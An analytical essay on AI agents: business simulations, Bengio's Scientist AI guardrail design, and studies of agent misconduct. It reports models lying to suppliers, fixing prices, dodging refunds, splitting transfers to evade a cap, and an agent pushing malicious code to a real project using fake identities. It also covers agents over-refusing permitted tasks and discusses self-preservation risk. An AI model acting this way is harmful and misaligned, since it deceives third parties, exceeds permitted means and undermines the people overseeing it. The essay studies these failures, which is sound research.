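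In the second phase, newer models and better tools nearly eliminated the weeks in which the shop sold goods at a loss, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Previously, it had responded to requests with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined, but that agent granted about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents favoured a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

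The procedure is a small fixed workflow inside an agent, and it helped more than an extra layer of planning did. This doesn't show that a workflow could have run the whole shop, because nobody could have anticipated that customers would ask for tungsten cubes. Much of what customers enjoyed was that the agent handled odd requests like these.

Customers outside the company were harder for the agents to deal with. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The San Francisco store, which an Andon Labs agent runs, had few customers in September 2026 and was losing money fast. A Stockholm café did better at first. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks under Mona, an agent with a budget and full authority over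 operations.

Andon Labs ran a broader trial at the end of November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and web hosting, and could create other agents to help. They had to think of something that customers couldn't get from a chatbot, and they couldn't contact strangers to sell it. All 15 businesses lost money.

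On Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents made 12 sales in total and lost a combined $2,742. Claude's businesses made 11 of the sales and lost an average of $203. Astra's made none but came first with an average loss of $89, largely because Astra spent so little. Every agent would have done better by leaving the money in the bank. The test is harsh, since few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either. Still, the results don't support the idea that a business owner can already hand everything to an agent and expect a return.

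Business offers the clearest reason to want a planner that can reason about money and rivals, but real shops provide much weaker evidence that agents succeed than programming does. However, Andon Labs estimates that scores in the simulation have been rising by about $800 a month, and investors pay for what they expect a product to do later as well as for what it does now.

### Lies, cartels and unpaid refunds

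Some of the simulated profits came from conduct that could lead to legal action against a real company. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied repeatedly to suppliers. In one run, it asked its supplier for a discount and was refused, then told a rival supplier that it was already paying the prices it had requested. The rival matched them. In another run, it multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its price history.

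The other models cheated in different ways. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to conceal duplicate deliveries. Claude World quotes the end-of-year review in which Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. Although it had bought from competitors, the same model told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, and it got a 40% discount.

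Agents have tried to fix prices in the Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Inc. quotes Opus 4.6 asking a rival to join it in charging $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games and then broke 11 agreements, many more than its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a separate set of business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

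The instructions encouraged single-mindedness. When Opus 4.6 ran the machine, its prompt told it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. A later version of the prompt drops that phrase but still tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts. A new manager given the same orders would probably assume that they didn't permit fraud, and the models could have assumed so too.

Many of the models also seemed to know that nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices and had no rule against it, then raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that such results don't prove a model would do the same in a live business. In Anthropic's real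 shop, Claudius was instead far too generous, but it ran on older models, so the difference may have little to do with the customers being real.

Models don't always behave worse when they recognize the test. Fable 5 at first rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but planned it later in the same run. Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper about the test. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed or a customer complained, 新智元 reports. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. Its suspicion made it trade too cautiously, though Andon Labs thinks this explains only part of its low score.

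Whether cheating is profitable matters for the argument about incentives, because developers who reward results will also reward any lie that improves them. Individual lies clearly raised profits, as the matched quote and the 40% discount show. Across models, the link between dishonesty and profit is much weaker, so a buyer who wants profit doesn't yet have to accept a dishonest agent. GPT-6 Astra never lied, by Andon Labs' count, and it earned more than GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which all did. Fable 5 started every cartel in its Arena games and still finished behind both rivals. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, but mainly because it fell for scams and managed its machine badly.

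### When gaining resources is the job

Making money is a way of gaining power in Carlsmith's sense, but here it was the task, so a growing bank balance is not a sign of misalignment. The objection is to how the agents went about it. Fable 5 came closest to seeking power over someone else when it planned to sell stock to a competitor and so lock him "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A real owner might welcome a wholesale customer, but few owners would want an agent to risk price-fixing on their behalf, since it is a crime in the United States.

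Even so, it is hard to say how much of this was unintended. An agent that lies because its instructions mention only money may be following them too literally rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The cases are better evidence about Thorstad's narrower claim that an agent's other values can hold it back. Opus 5.5 partly fits that claim, since it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. But both models lied to suppliers, so whatever restrained them prevented only some kinds of wrongdoing.

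Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules". This kind of restraint depends on people watching, which is presumably why an Andon Labs co-founder says in *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* that such models can't run real businesses without human supervision.

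None of these agents had to choose between its profits and its owner's control. The money was worthless outside the game, and the published accounts describe agents cheating suppliers, customers and rivals, but not resisting an attempt to stop them. Andon Labs could test for such resistance by having the owner order an agent to hand over its machine and cash halfway through a profitable year, then checking whether it complied or hid some of the money first.

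## Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic predictor

The agents in Andon Labs' simulations lied to suppliers when it was profitable. Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI with at least as much knowledge of the world as those agents, but with nothing to gain from lying. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed such a system, which they named Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematical account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to make the system dangerous.

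Scientist AI would answer questions on any subject, so it could substitute for agents in far more kinds of work than DeepMind's hurricane model, which is also non-agentic but only predicts the weather.

### Intelligence without goals

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues break agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. For example, someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no way to act. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that labels photographs isn't if its training rewards only accurate probabilities.

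They claim that an AI system needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and only report probabilities. It would probably know what would happen if someone turned it off, but it wouldn't use that knowledge to choose its answers, so it would lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense.

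### One question, from source to answer

Suppose a water company asks Scientist AI whether a cheap new pipe coating would keep the lead in a town's tap water below the legal limit for five years. The 2026 design has three stages: preparing the data, making a prediction, and deciding whether to release that prediction.

Before training, a program rewrites every source as a record of something that definitely happened. If the coating's manufacturer claims in a 2025 brochure that the coating lasts 20 years, the program records that the manufacturer made this claim, with the date and place of publication, but not that the claim is true. A resident's post reading "This stuff is poison!" becomes a record that the resident wrote those words. The program enters only direct measurements (such as lead readings from a test pipe), proofs and the results of computations as plain facts.

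An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its writer would, and may pick up the writer's aims. Scientist AI would instead have to explain why the writer wrote the text. For example, a manufacturer may praise its coating because the coating works, because the company wants to sell it, or both.

The Predictor, a neural network, then learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given these records and the details of the question. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which weighs every possible theory by how simple it is and how well it explains the data:

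weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data under that theory

The ideal answer is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If two equally good theories put the chance of a lead leak at 0% and 40%, the answer is 20%. Ordinary training could produce a model that uses only one of the two theories.

No computer can average over every theory, so the Predictor approximates the result. A companion model, the Explainer, helps by proposing intermediate statements, such as "The coating lasts at least five years in water this acidic." If a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer has to include a statement about whether that claim is true. This rule is meant to keep the Predictor from learning only what people say.

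Suppose the Predictor gives the statement about acidic water a 70% chance of being true. It gives the town a 95% chance of staying below the lead limit if the statement is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. The combined estimate is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.755

or about 76%. Without the intermediate step, the Predictor might have given a hasty answer of 90%. With many intermediate statements, the system would sample combinations of them and average the results.

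Finally, ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. People have to specify a harmful event in advance, such as lead poisoning in more than 100 residents. The Predictor estimates the chance of that event if the system releases its answer (*p*₁) and if it stays silent (*p*₀). A guardrail then calculates the change in the log-odds of harm:

Δ = ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))

If releasing the answer would raise the chance of mass poisoning from 0.1% to 0.2%, Δ is about 0.69. The company then gets its prediction of 76% if the threshold is 1, but no prediction if the threshold is 0.5.

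Setting the threshold is difficult because, for rare events, Δ depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two chances. A rise from one in a million to two in a million also gives a Δ of 0.69, so a strict guardrail would block some answers that add very little risk. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe choice. If the town's old pipes are already leaking lead, silence could do more harm than an answer. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

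### Training that ignores consequences

The main safety rule is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. Developers finalize the data before training begins, and the training objective measures only how far the Predictor's estimates are from the posterior. Developers also can't choose between versions of the Predictor by checking which version's published forecasts came true, because a version could do well on that test by making the world more predictable. If the water company later measures the lead in its pipes, developers can add the readings to the data for a new training run. YouTube trained its recommender in nearly the opposite way, by rewarding it for what viewers did after seeing its suggestions.

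Accuracy alone wouldn't keep a predictor from steering events. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast affects the odds. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A predictor with the hidden goal of moving the marker to 10 could forecast a 75% chance of a step right when the marker was below 10 and a 25% chance when it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the marker would drift to 10.

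The formal definition of consequence-invariance excludes this trick through a symmetry rule. If the system's starting assumptions treat two futures alike, swapping those futures must swap the predictions too. Here left and right are interchangeable, so the forecast of a step right from 5 must equal the forecast of a step left from −5. A predictor using the trick breaks this rule, because it forecasts a step right with 75% confidence from both places. But a predictor that always steered the marker towards 0 would satisfy the rule, because its forecasts would be mirror images. The protection therefore depends on finding suitable symmetries in the real world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that consequence-invariance is hard to test for by observing a system's behaviour.

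Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so more than one forecast can be accurate. If a published 5% chance of a bank failure keeps depositors calm and a published 90% chance starts a run, both forecasts could be right. Training gives the Predictor no reason to prefer one, so the surrounding code has to choose by a stated rule, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm. That choice affects the bank's future, but people can at least read the rule. The 2025 paper suggests instead asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

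### The safety theorem

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that the guardrail lets through raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. This increase is measured under the ideal posterior, so hazards that the data don't reveal don't count.

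To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far their estimates are from the posterior. They then show that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

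The proof is short. It applies the two limits to each group and adds up the results. It assumes that some finite *C* exists, and that training can't produce a Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. How reassuring the theorem is depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking that *R* and *C* are small.

The paper argues that dangerous Predictors should be rare because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, making 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

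Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure is a poor guide to a real network, whose mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that had learned to underestimate the harm of flattery might make all 10,000 mistakes because of that flaw. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn in the paper's appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with changes that training barely penalises.

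The argument that *C* is small relies on consequence-invariance, meaning that training never rewards a Predictor for its effects in the world. Training could therefore favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

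Even with a perfect Predictor, answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a serious risk. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added, the total increase would be 10, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Anyone who deployed the system would have to limit the total risk from the whole series of answers as well as the risk from each one.

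### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from their safety argument:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- data or starting assumptions that someone has rigged
- questions designed to trick the system
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact.

The paper also lists only the requirements for the program that rewrites the sources, not the program itself, although the rest of the design depends on this program. Someone would have to separate claims from facts across an enormous amount of text, with few enough errors that the Predictor could still learn what a plain factual statement means.

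People also have to define the harmful event. The paper concedes that a definition good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But it argues that a rougher definition is enough, because the training objective doesn't reward the Predictor for avoiding the event or for getting round the definition.

Carlsmith's worry that planning might arise as a by-product of training also applies to Scientist AI. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think planning wouldn't arise this way. First, a theory that includes a hidden agenda takes longer to state, and 10 extra bits divide its starting weight by 1,024. Second, a network with limited computing power would make worse predictions if it used some of that power for scheming.

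The penalty for length applies to the theories the system considers, but a planner could also form in the network's weights, which aren't written as a theory. The 2026 paper argues that such a planner would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to make coordinated errors, which training penalises. The paper acknowledges that the network might have beliefs it can't express in words, and that this argument only partly addresses them.

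The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long scheme hard to carry out. But a program that included earlier answers in each new question would give it a memory.

### Work that a predictor could do

Forecasting is the most natural use. A company could ask how a rival would respond to a price cut, or a government could ask whether a treaty would hold. The answers would draw on knowledge of money and power, but the people asking would make the plans. These questions lack most of what helped the hurricane model, including a long and detailed record.

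In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to need less data than language models do, because describing how the world works is simpler than answering every question about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo could use the rules to generate as many practice games as it needed. Scientist AI would learn compact theories from its data and use them to generate practice questions in the same way. Bengio and colleagues concede that this approach has usually been less successful when a system has to learn the rules for itself.

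The system could also propose hypotheses and experiments. Suppose two equally likely theories explain why a battery keeps failing. A test would settle the question and yield one bit of information if the theories predict opposite results, but it would yield none if they predict the same result. The design includes a generator that proposes an experiment more often the more information it is expected to provide, and people then carry out the experiments.

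This partly answers Gwern's argument that systems learn better when they choose their own data. But choosing an experiment for its expected result is a modest form of planning, even if the only goal is information. Bengio and colleagues warn that designers would have to prevent such a system from tampering with its sources of information.

A predictor could also check agents' actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding code compares these estimates with preset limits before allowing the installation. Lu and Bengio would add restricted permissions, independent checks and separate monitoring.

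This protection would be expensive because the buyer would need two powerful systems. The 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might get around it. False alarms would also take up staff time. If an agent took 500 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of them, someone would have to deal with five needless interruptions a day.

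A predictor used this way complements an agent rather than replacing it. If it worked well, it would make agents safer and therefore more attractive to buyers. Its success would suggest that agents are easier to control, but it would not show that people could manage without them.

### When code keeps asking what to do

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. Suppose a program runs a vending machine business and is choosing among 50 emails to send to a supplier. For each email, it asks the Predictor how likely the business is to end the year with more than $10,000 if it sends that email. It sends the one with the highest probability, adds the supplier's reply to its next questions, and repeats the process. The Predictor isn't trying to make a profit, but the program and the Predictor together are an agent for the same reason that Carlsmith's automated chief executive is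 one.

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could build such a loop without meaning to create an agent, and the 2026 paper states that its guarantees "do not preclude" making the Predictor part of an agentic system.

An agent built on an honest Predictor could still lie. Suppose a truthful email gives the business a 40% chance of reaching $10,000, while one that invents a rival's quote gives it a 55% chance. The Predictor would report both chances accurately, and the program would send the false one. A guardrail would stop it only if the harmful event was defined to include deceiving suppliers and the threshold was low enough.

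The same applies to a plan to stop the owner from closing the business. One of the 2026 paper's sample harmful events is people losing the ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. A guardrail could therefore block such a plan, as long as the owner left the guardrail on.

Like the bicycle company's system, this agent would still be easier to control than one built as a single piece. Its objective is a line of code, so the owner could replace "profit" with "satisfied customers" and have an agent with a different goal the same day. This is a safety advantage, but it comes from a better way of building agents rather than an alternative to them.

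Asking the Predictor for a whole plan would be riskier. According to the 2025 paper, sampling plans that are likely to succeed might amount to maximising a reward. If the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may also favour plans that exploit gaps in those rules. For example, a plan to make $50,000 from the vending machine without lying might have the agent mislead suppliers with technically true statements.

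Bengio and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. They suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, would be a good starting point for a safer design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of the organisation's current research.

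### Whether it could compete

The same announcement claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. At most, that is true of the predictions. Buyers care about finished work and its price, and a system that withholds some answers will finish less work.

The 2026 paper argues that the code surrounding the Predictor can search for information, run experiments and use tools, then rewrite the results as records before the Predictor sees them. This is its answer to the objection that a competitive AI system has to do these things. Developers could also train a component to choose the searches, as long as they rewarded it only for improving the predictions.

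This reply is most convincing for research, where better predictions are a large part of what the customer wants. Consequence-invariance allows some learning by trial and error, since the Explainer could learn which intermediate statements lead to better estimates. But it forbids rewarding the Predictor for completing a customer's project. If Soares is right that skill at long tasks comes from learning to reach a target despite obstacles, this rule could make Scientist AI much worse than ordinary agents at the work where agents should be most valuable.

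Another difficulty is the amount of computation required. In the vending example, the program needs at least 50 predictions to choose one email, or 1,000 evaluations if each prediction averages over 20 sets of intermediate statements. An ordinary agent just writes the email. The program could ask an ordinary agent to suggest a few good options, which the 2026 paper allows, but its owner would then be relying on the kind of system that Scientist AI was meant to replace.

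Developers also couldn't build the full version from existing language models, because those models learned by imitating people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor needn't be less capable, because it could reproduce a language model's output by estimating how likely each possible word is to come next in a document. They describe this as an engineering requirement that they haven't yet verified. If the Predictor can do this, a user could also run an ordinary language-model agent on top of it, which would bring back the imitation of human aims that the design is supposed to avoid.

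The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the proposed methods of learning theories only in narrow subjects and with networks much smaller than the leading AI models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and test core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

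In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models to estimate the risks of proposed actions and give short explanations. An adapted model would be much easier to build, but it would start from a model trained to imitate people, so the theorem's assumptions wouldn't hold. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to the models they already use. One LawZero employee told the publication that an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come "at the end".

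## Whether the ability to act brings misaligned behaviour

Bengio's design would give up some of an agent's usefulness for safety. This tradeoff makes sense only if whatever makes agents useful also makes them dangerous, and whether it does depends on the kind of harm.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent might misread a folder's name and delete the payroll records. This harm comes from acting, since a chatbot with the same confusion would only have given bad advice, which somebody could ignore. The agent might instead delete backups it was told to keep, because that was the quickest way to finish. It would then be using forbidden means to do its task, like the agents that lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated shops. Or it might seek power for its own ends, by copying itself to another server so that nobody could remove it, even though this didn't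 help with the task. Carlsmith's argument doesn't strictly require an agent with ends of its own, because a machine might resist shutdown just to finish fetching the coffee. But it does require agents that gain or keep power against people's wishes, and deleting payroll records by mistake isn't evidence of that.

### The same requests with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two language models the same banking requests with and without the ability to move money. The models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both weak by the standards of late 2026. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get round the cap. Of the 250 requests, 50 were plain and the rest added some difficulty or pressure. Each model handled every request as a chatbot without tools,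 as an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and as an agent whose forbidden transfers the software blocked, for a total of 1,500 runs.

The table compares how often the models gave advice that broke the rules with how often they made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Request | Llama, advice | Llama, with tools | Mistral, advice | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
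| Ambiguous wording | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

"Operational violations" rose from zero in text alone to as much as 85% with tools, but the zero is true by definition, because an operational violation is a forbidden transfer and a model without a transfer tool can't attempt one. It is fairer to compare the transfers models made with tools to the advice they gave without them. On that comparison, Llama did behave worse with tools, since it never recommended breaking the rules but often broke them when it could act. Mistral did equally badly in emergencies with or without tools.

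In one example, the user wants to move $2,000 as an internal correction. The chatbot refuses, citing the cap. The agent does the task by a forbidden means, splitting the sum into two transfers of $1,000. When the software blocks violations, the agent tries to send the full $2,000, which could be carelessness. Neither attempt gains the model anything for itself. A bank transfer also takes almost no planning, so the experiment shows much more about the effect of giving a model tools than about the effect of making it an agent in Carlsmith's sense.

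Yu and colleagues also argue that guardrails hide misbehaviour, because Llama attempted a violation in 82% of the arithmetic runs but completed one in only 41%. The gap may come from how they counted. If software blocked forbidden transfers in 50 of those 100 runs and allowed them in the other 50, and Llama attempted violations equally often in both sets, it would have completed exactly half as many as it attempted.

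### An attack on a real software project

A more worrying case arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions,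 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", part of the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, it misunderstood its situation and did not knowingly attack a stranger. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run. Agents on long jobs periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the internet's responses, so nothing the model did reached anyone.

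With all 16 factual clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 still continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. Yet with only about four of them, when the researchers asked separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding an explicit order not to attack worked much better than adding facts. It cut the rate of attacking or preparing to attack to 3 runs in 25, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The order might have worked better still in the user's instructions than in a summary.

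Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued attacks that, when asked, they said would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued one. The replays began with an attack already under way, so they measure how hard it is to stop a model, not how often models start attacks.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI planted as a target, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which made the attack look acceptable, and they suspect "motivated reasoning" aimed at finishing the task. The fact that all the arguments favoured the attack is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the maintainer really was human, so the only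 wrong conclusion available was that the maintainer was simulated. Replaying the run with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model also makes errors that hinder the task. But Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Overall, this looks like an agent pursuing its task by forbidden means. Breaking into someone else's project is also a way of gaining power, but here the power was a means of doing the exercise. The order not to attack comes closest to testing whether an agent gives up a plan when told to. Mythos 5 usually did, unlike the agent in Carlsmith's argument, but three failures in 25 would be intolerable in an agent with access to anything important.

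### Where the behaviour comes from

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this behaviour to how developers train models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, including the patterns of pursuing goals, protecting oneself and controlling one's circumstances that are common in it. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earned reward in solving problems, completing tasks with tools and pleasing human raters. After training, the model behaves as if rewards were still coming, and chooses actions likely to produce the results that earned them. Bengio stresses that words like "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism and don't imply consciousness.

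Rewarding results could teach a model to break rules. Suppose an honest method completes a training task 60% of the time and a forbidden shortcut completes it 90% of the time. If graders catch a fraction *q* of the shortcuts and give them no reward, the shortcut earns a reward with probability 0.9 × (1 − *q*). When graders catch less than a third of the shortcuts, this probability is above 0.6, so training would favour the shortcut.

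Bengio also expects self-preservation to emerge without anyone asking for it, because of instrumental convergence, and he expects agents with overlapping goals to work together. The AISI incident fits the reasoning about rewards for finished tasks, but the replays didn't test self-preservation. Flattery, another of Bengio's examples, needs no tools, because a chatbot can learn to tell people what they want to hear. On his account, then, the ability to act gives existing misaligned tendencies more ways to do damage rather than creating them, although training a model to act can add new ones.

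Carelessness could explain some of the same behaviour. In the replays, models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues see the absence of such reasoning in the other runs as a potential lack of caution.

Badly specified tasks also played a part. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the institute hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, and the institute accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. The case for a misunderstanding is stronger in four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected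 it to the real internet. A model told this has fair reason to think its targets are fake. But poor instructions can't explain why Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit order.

Agents may also misbehave because they are too eager to serve the user. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this excessive loyalty, as when a coding agent disables warnings to cover up an error, from self-preservation, as when an agent changes system settings so that it can keep running. Most of the ten models tested misbehaved more than 65% of the time. But a program wrote the dilemmas, rewrote any that weren't sharp enough, and made half of the available actions harmful, so even a model choosing at random would pick a harmful action half the time. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

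An agent's zeal for its task can also cause trouble outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that proposed code for matplotlib, a software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It was trying to gain influence over him, but apparently only to get its code accepted.

These explanations overlap, because training that rewards only finished tasks would tend to produce agents that neglect harm and take their instructions too far. The remedies they imply differ more. If carelessness and vague instructions are the main causes, clear instructions and a named safety lead should prevent most of the misaligned behaviour. If Bengio is right, those measures will work less well as agents improve, and developers will have to change the training itself, as he proposes to do with Scientist AI.

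### Whether better agents have to be more dangerous

Tools don't make every model break rules as often as Llama did. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on pairs of tasks that used the same tools. In each pair, one task looked risky but was permitted, while the other looked routine but involved a forbidden action. For example, an agent might have permission to delete sensitive customer files in one task, while in the other a legal order protects some ordinary-looking files. GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action in 99.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 99.9%. But they completed only 28.7% and 40.4% of the permitted tasks that looked risky.

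Caution can make an agent much less useful to a buyer. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. But the uncensored version avoided forbidden actions in only 66.4% of cases, compared with 97.4% for the original. That trade-off will tempt some buyers, but better design can make it less necessary. Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned about its permissions. Across ten systems, it raised completion of the permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and avoidance of forbidden actions by an average of 5.4.

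Good behaviour on such tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour on long, frustrating ones. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Opus 4.8 did so in 8% of runs and Mythos 5 in 60%, but the rate was only 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, which all came out later. The rate rose in OpenAI's later models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

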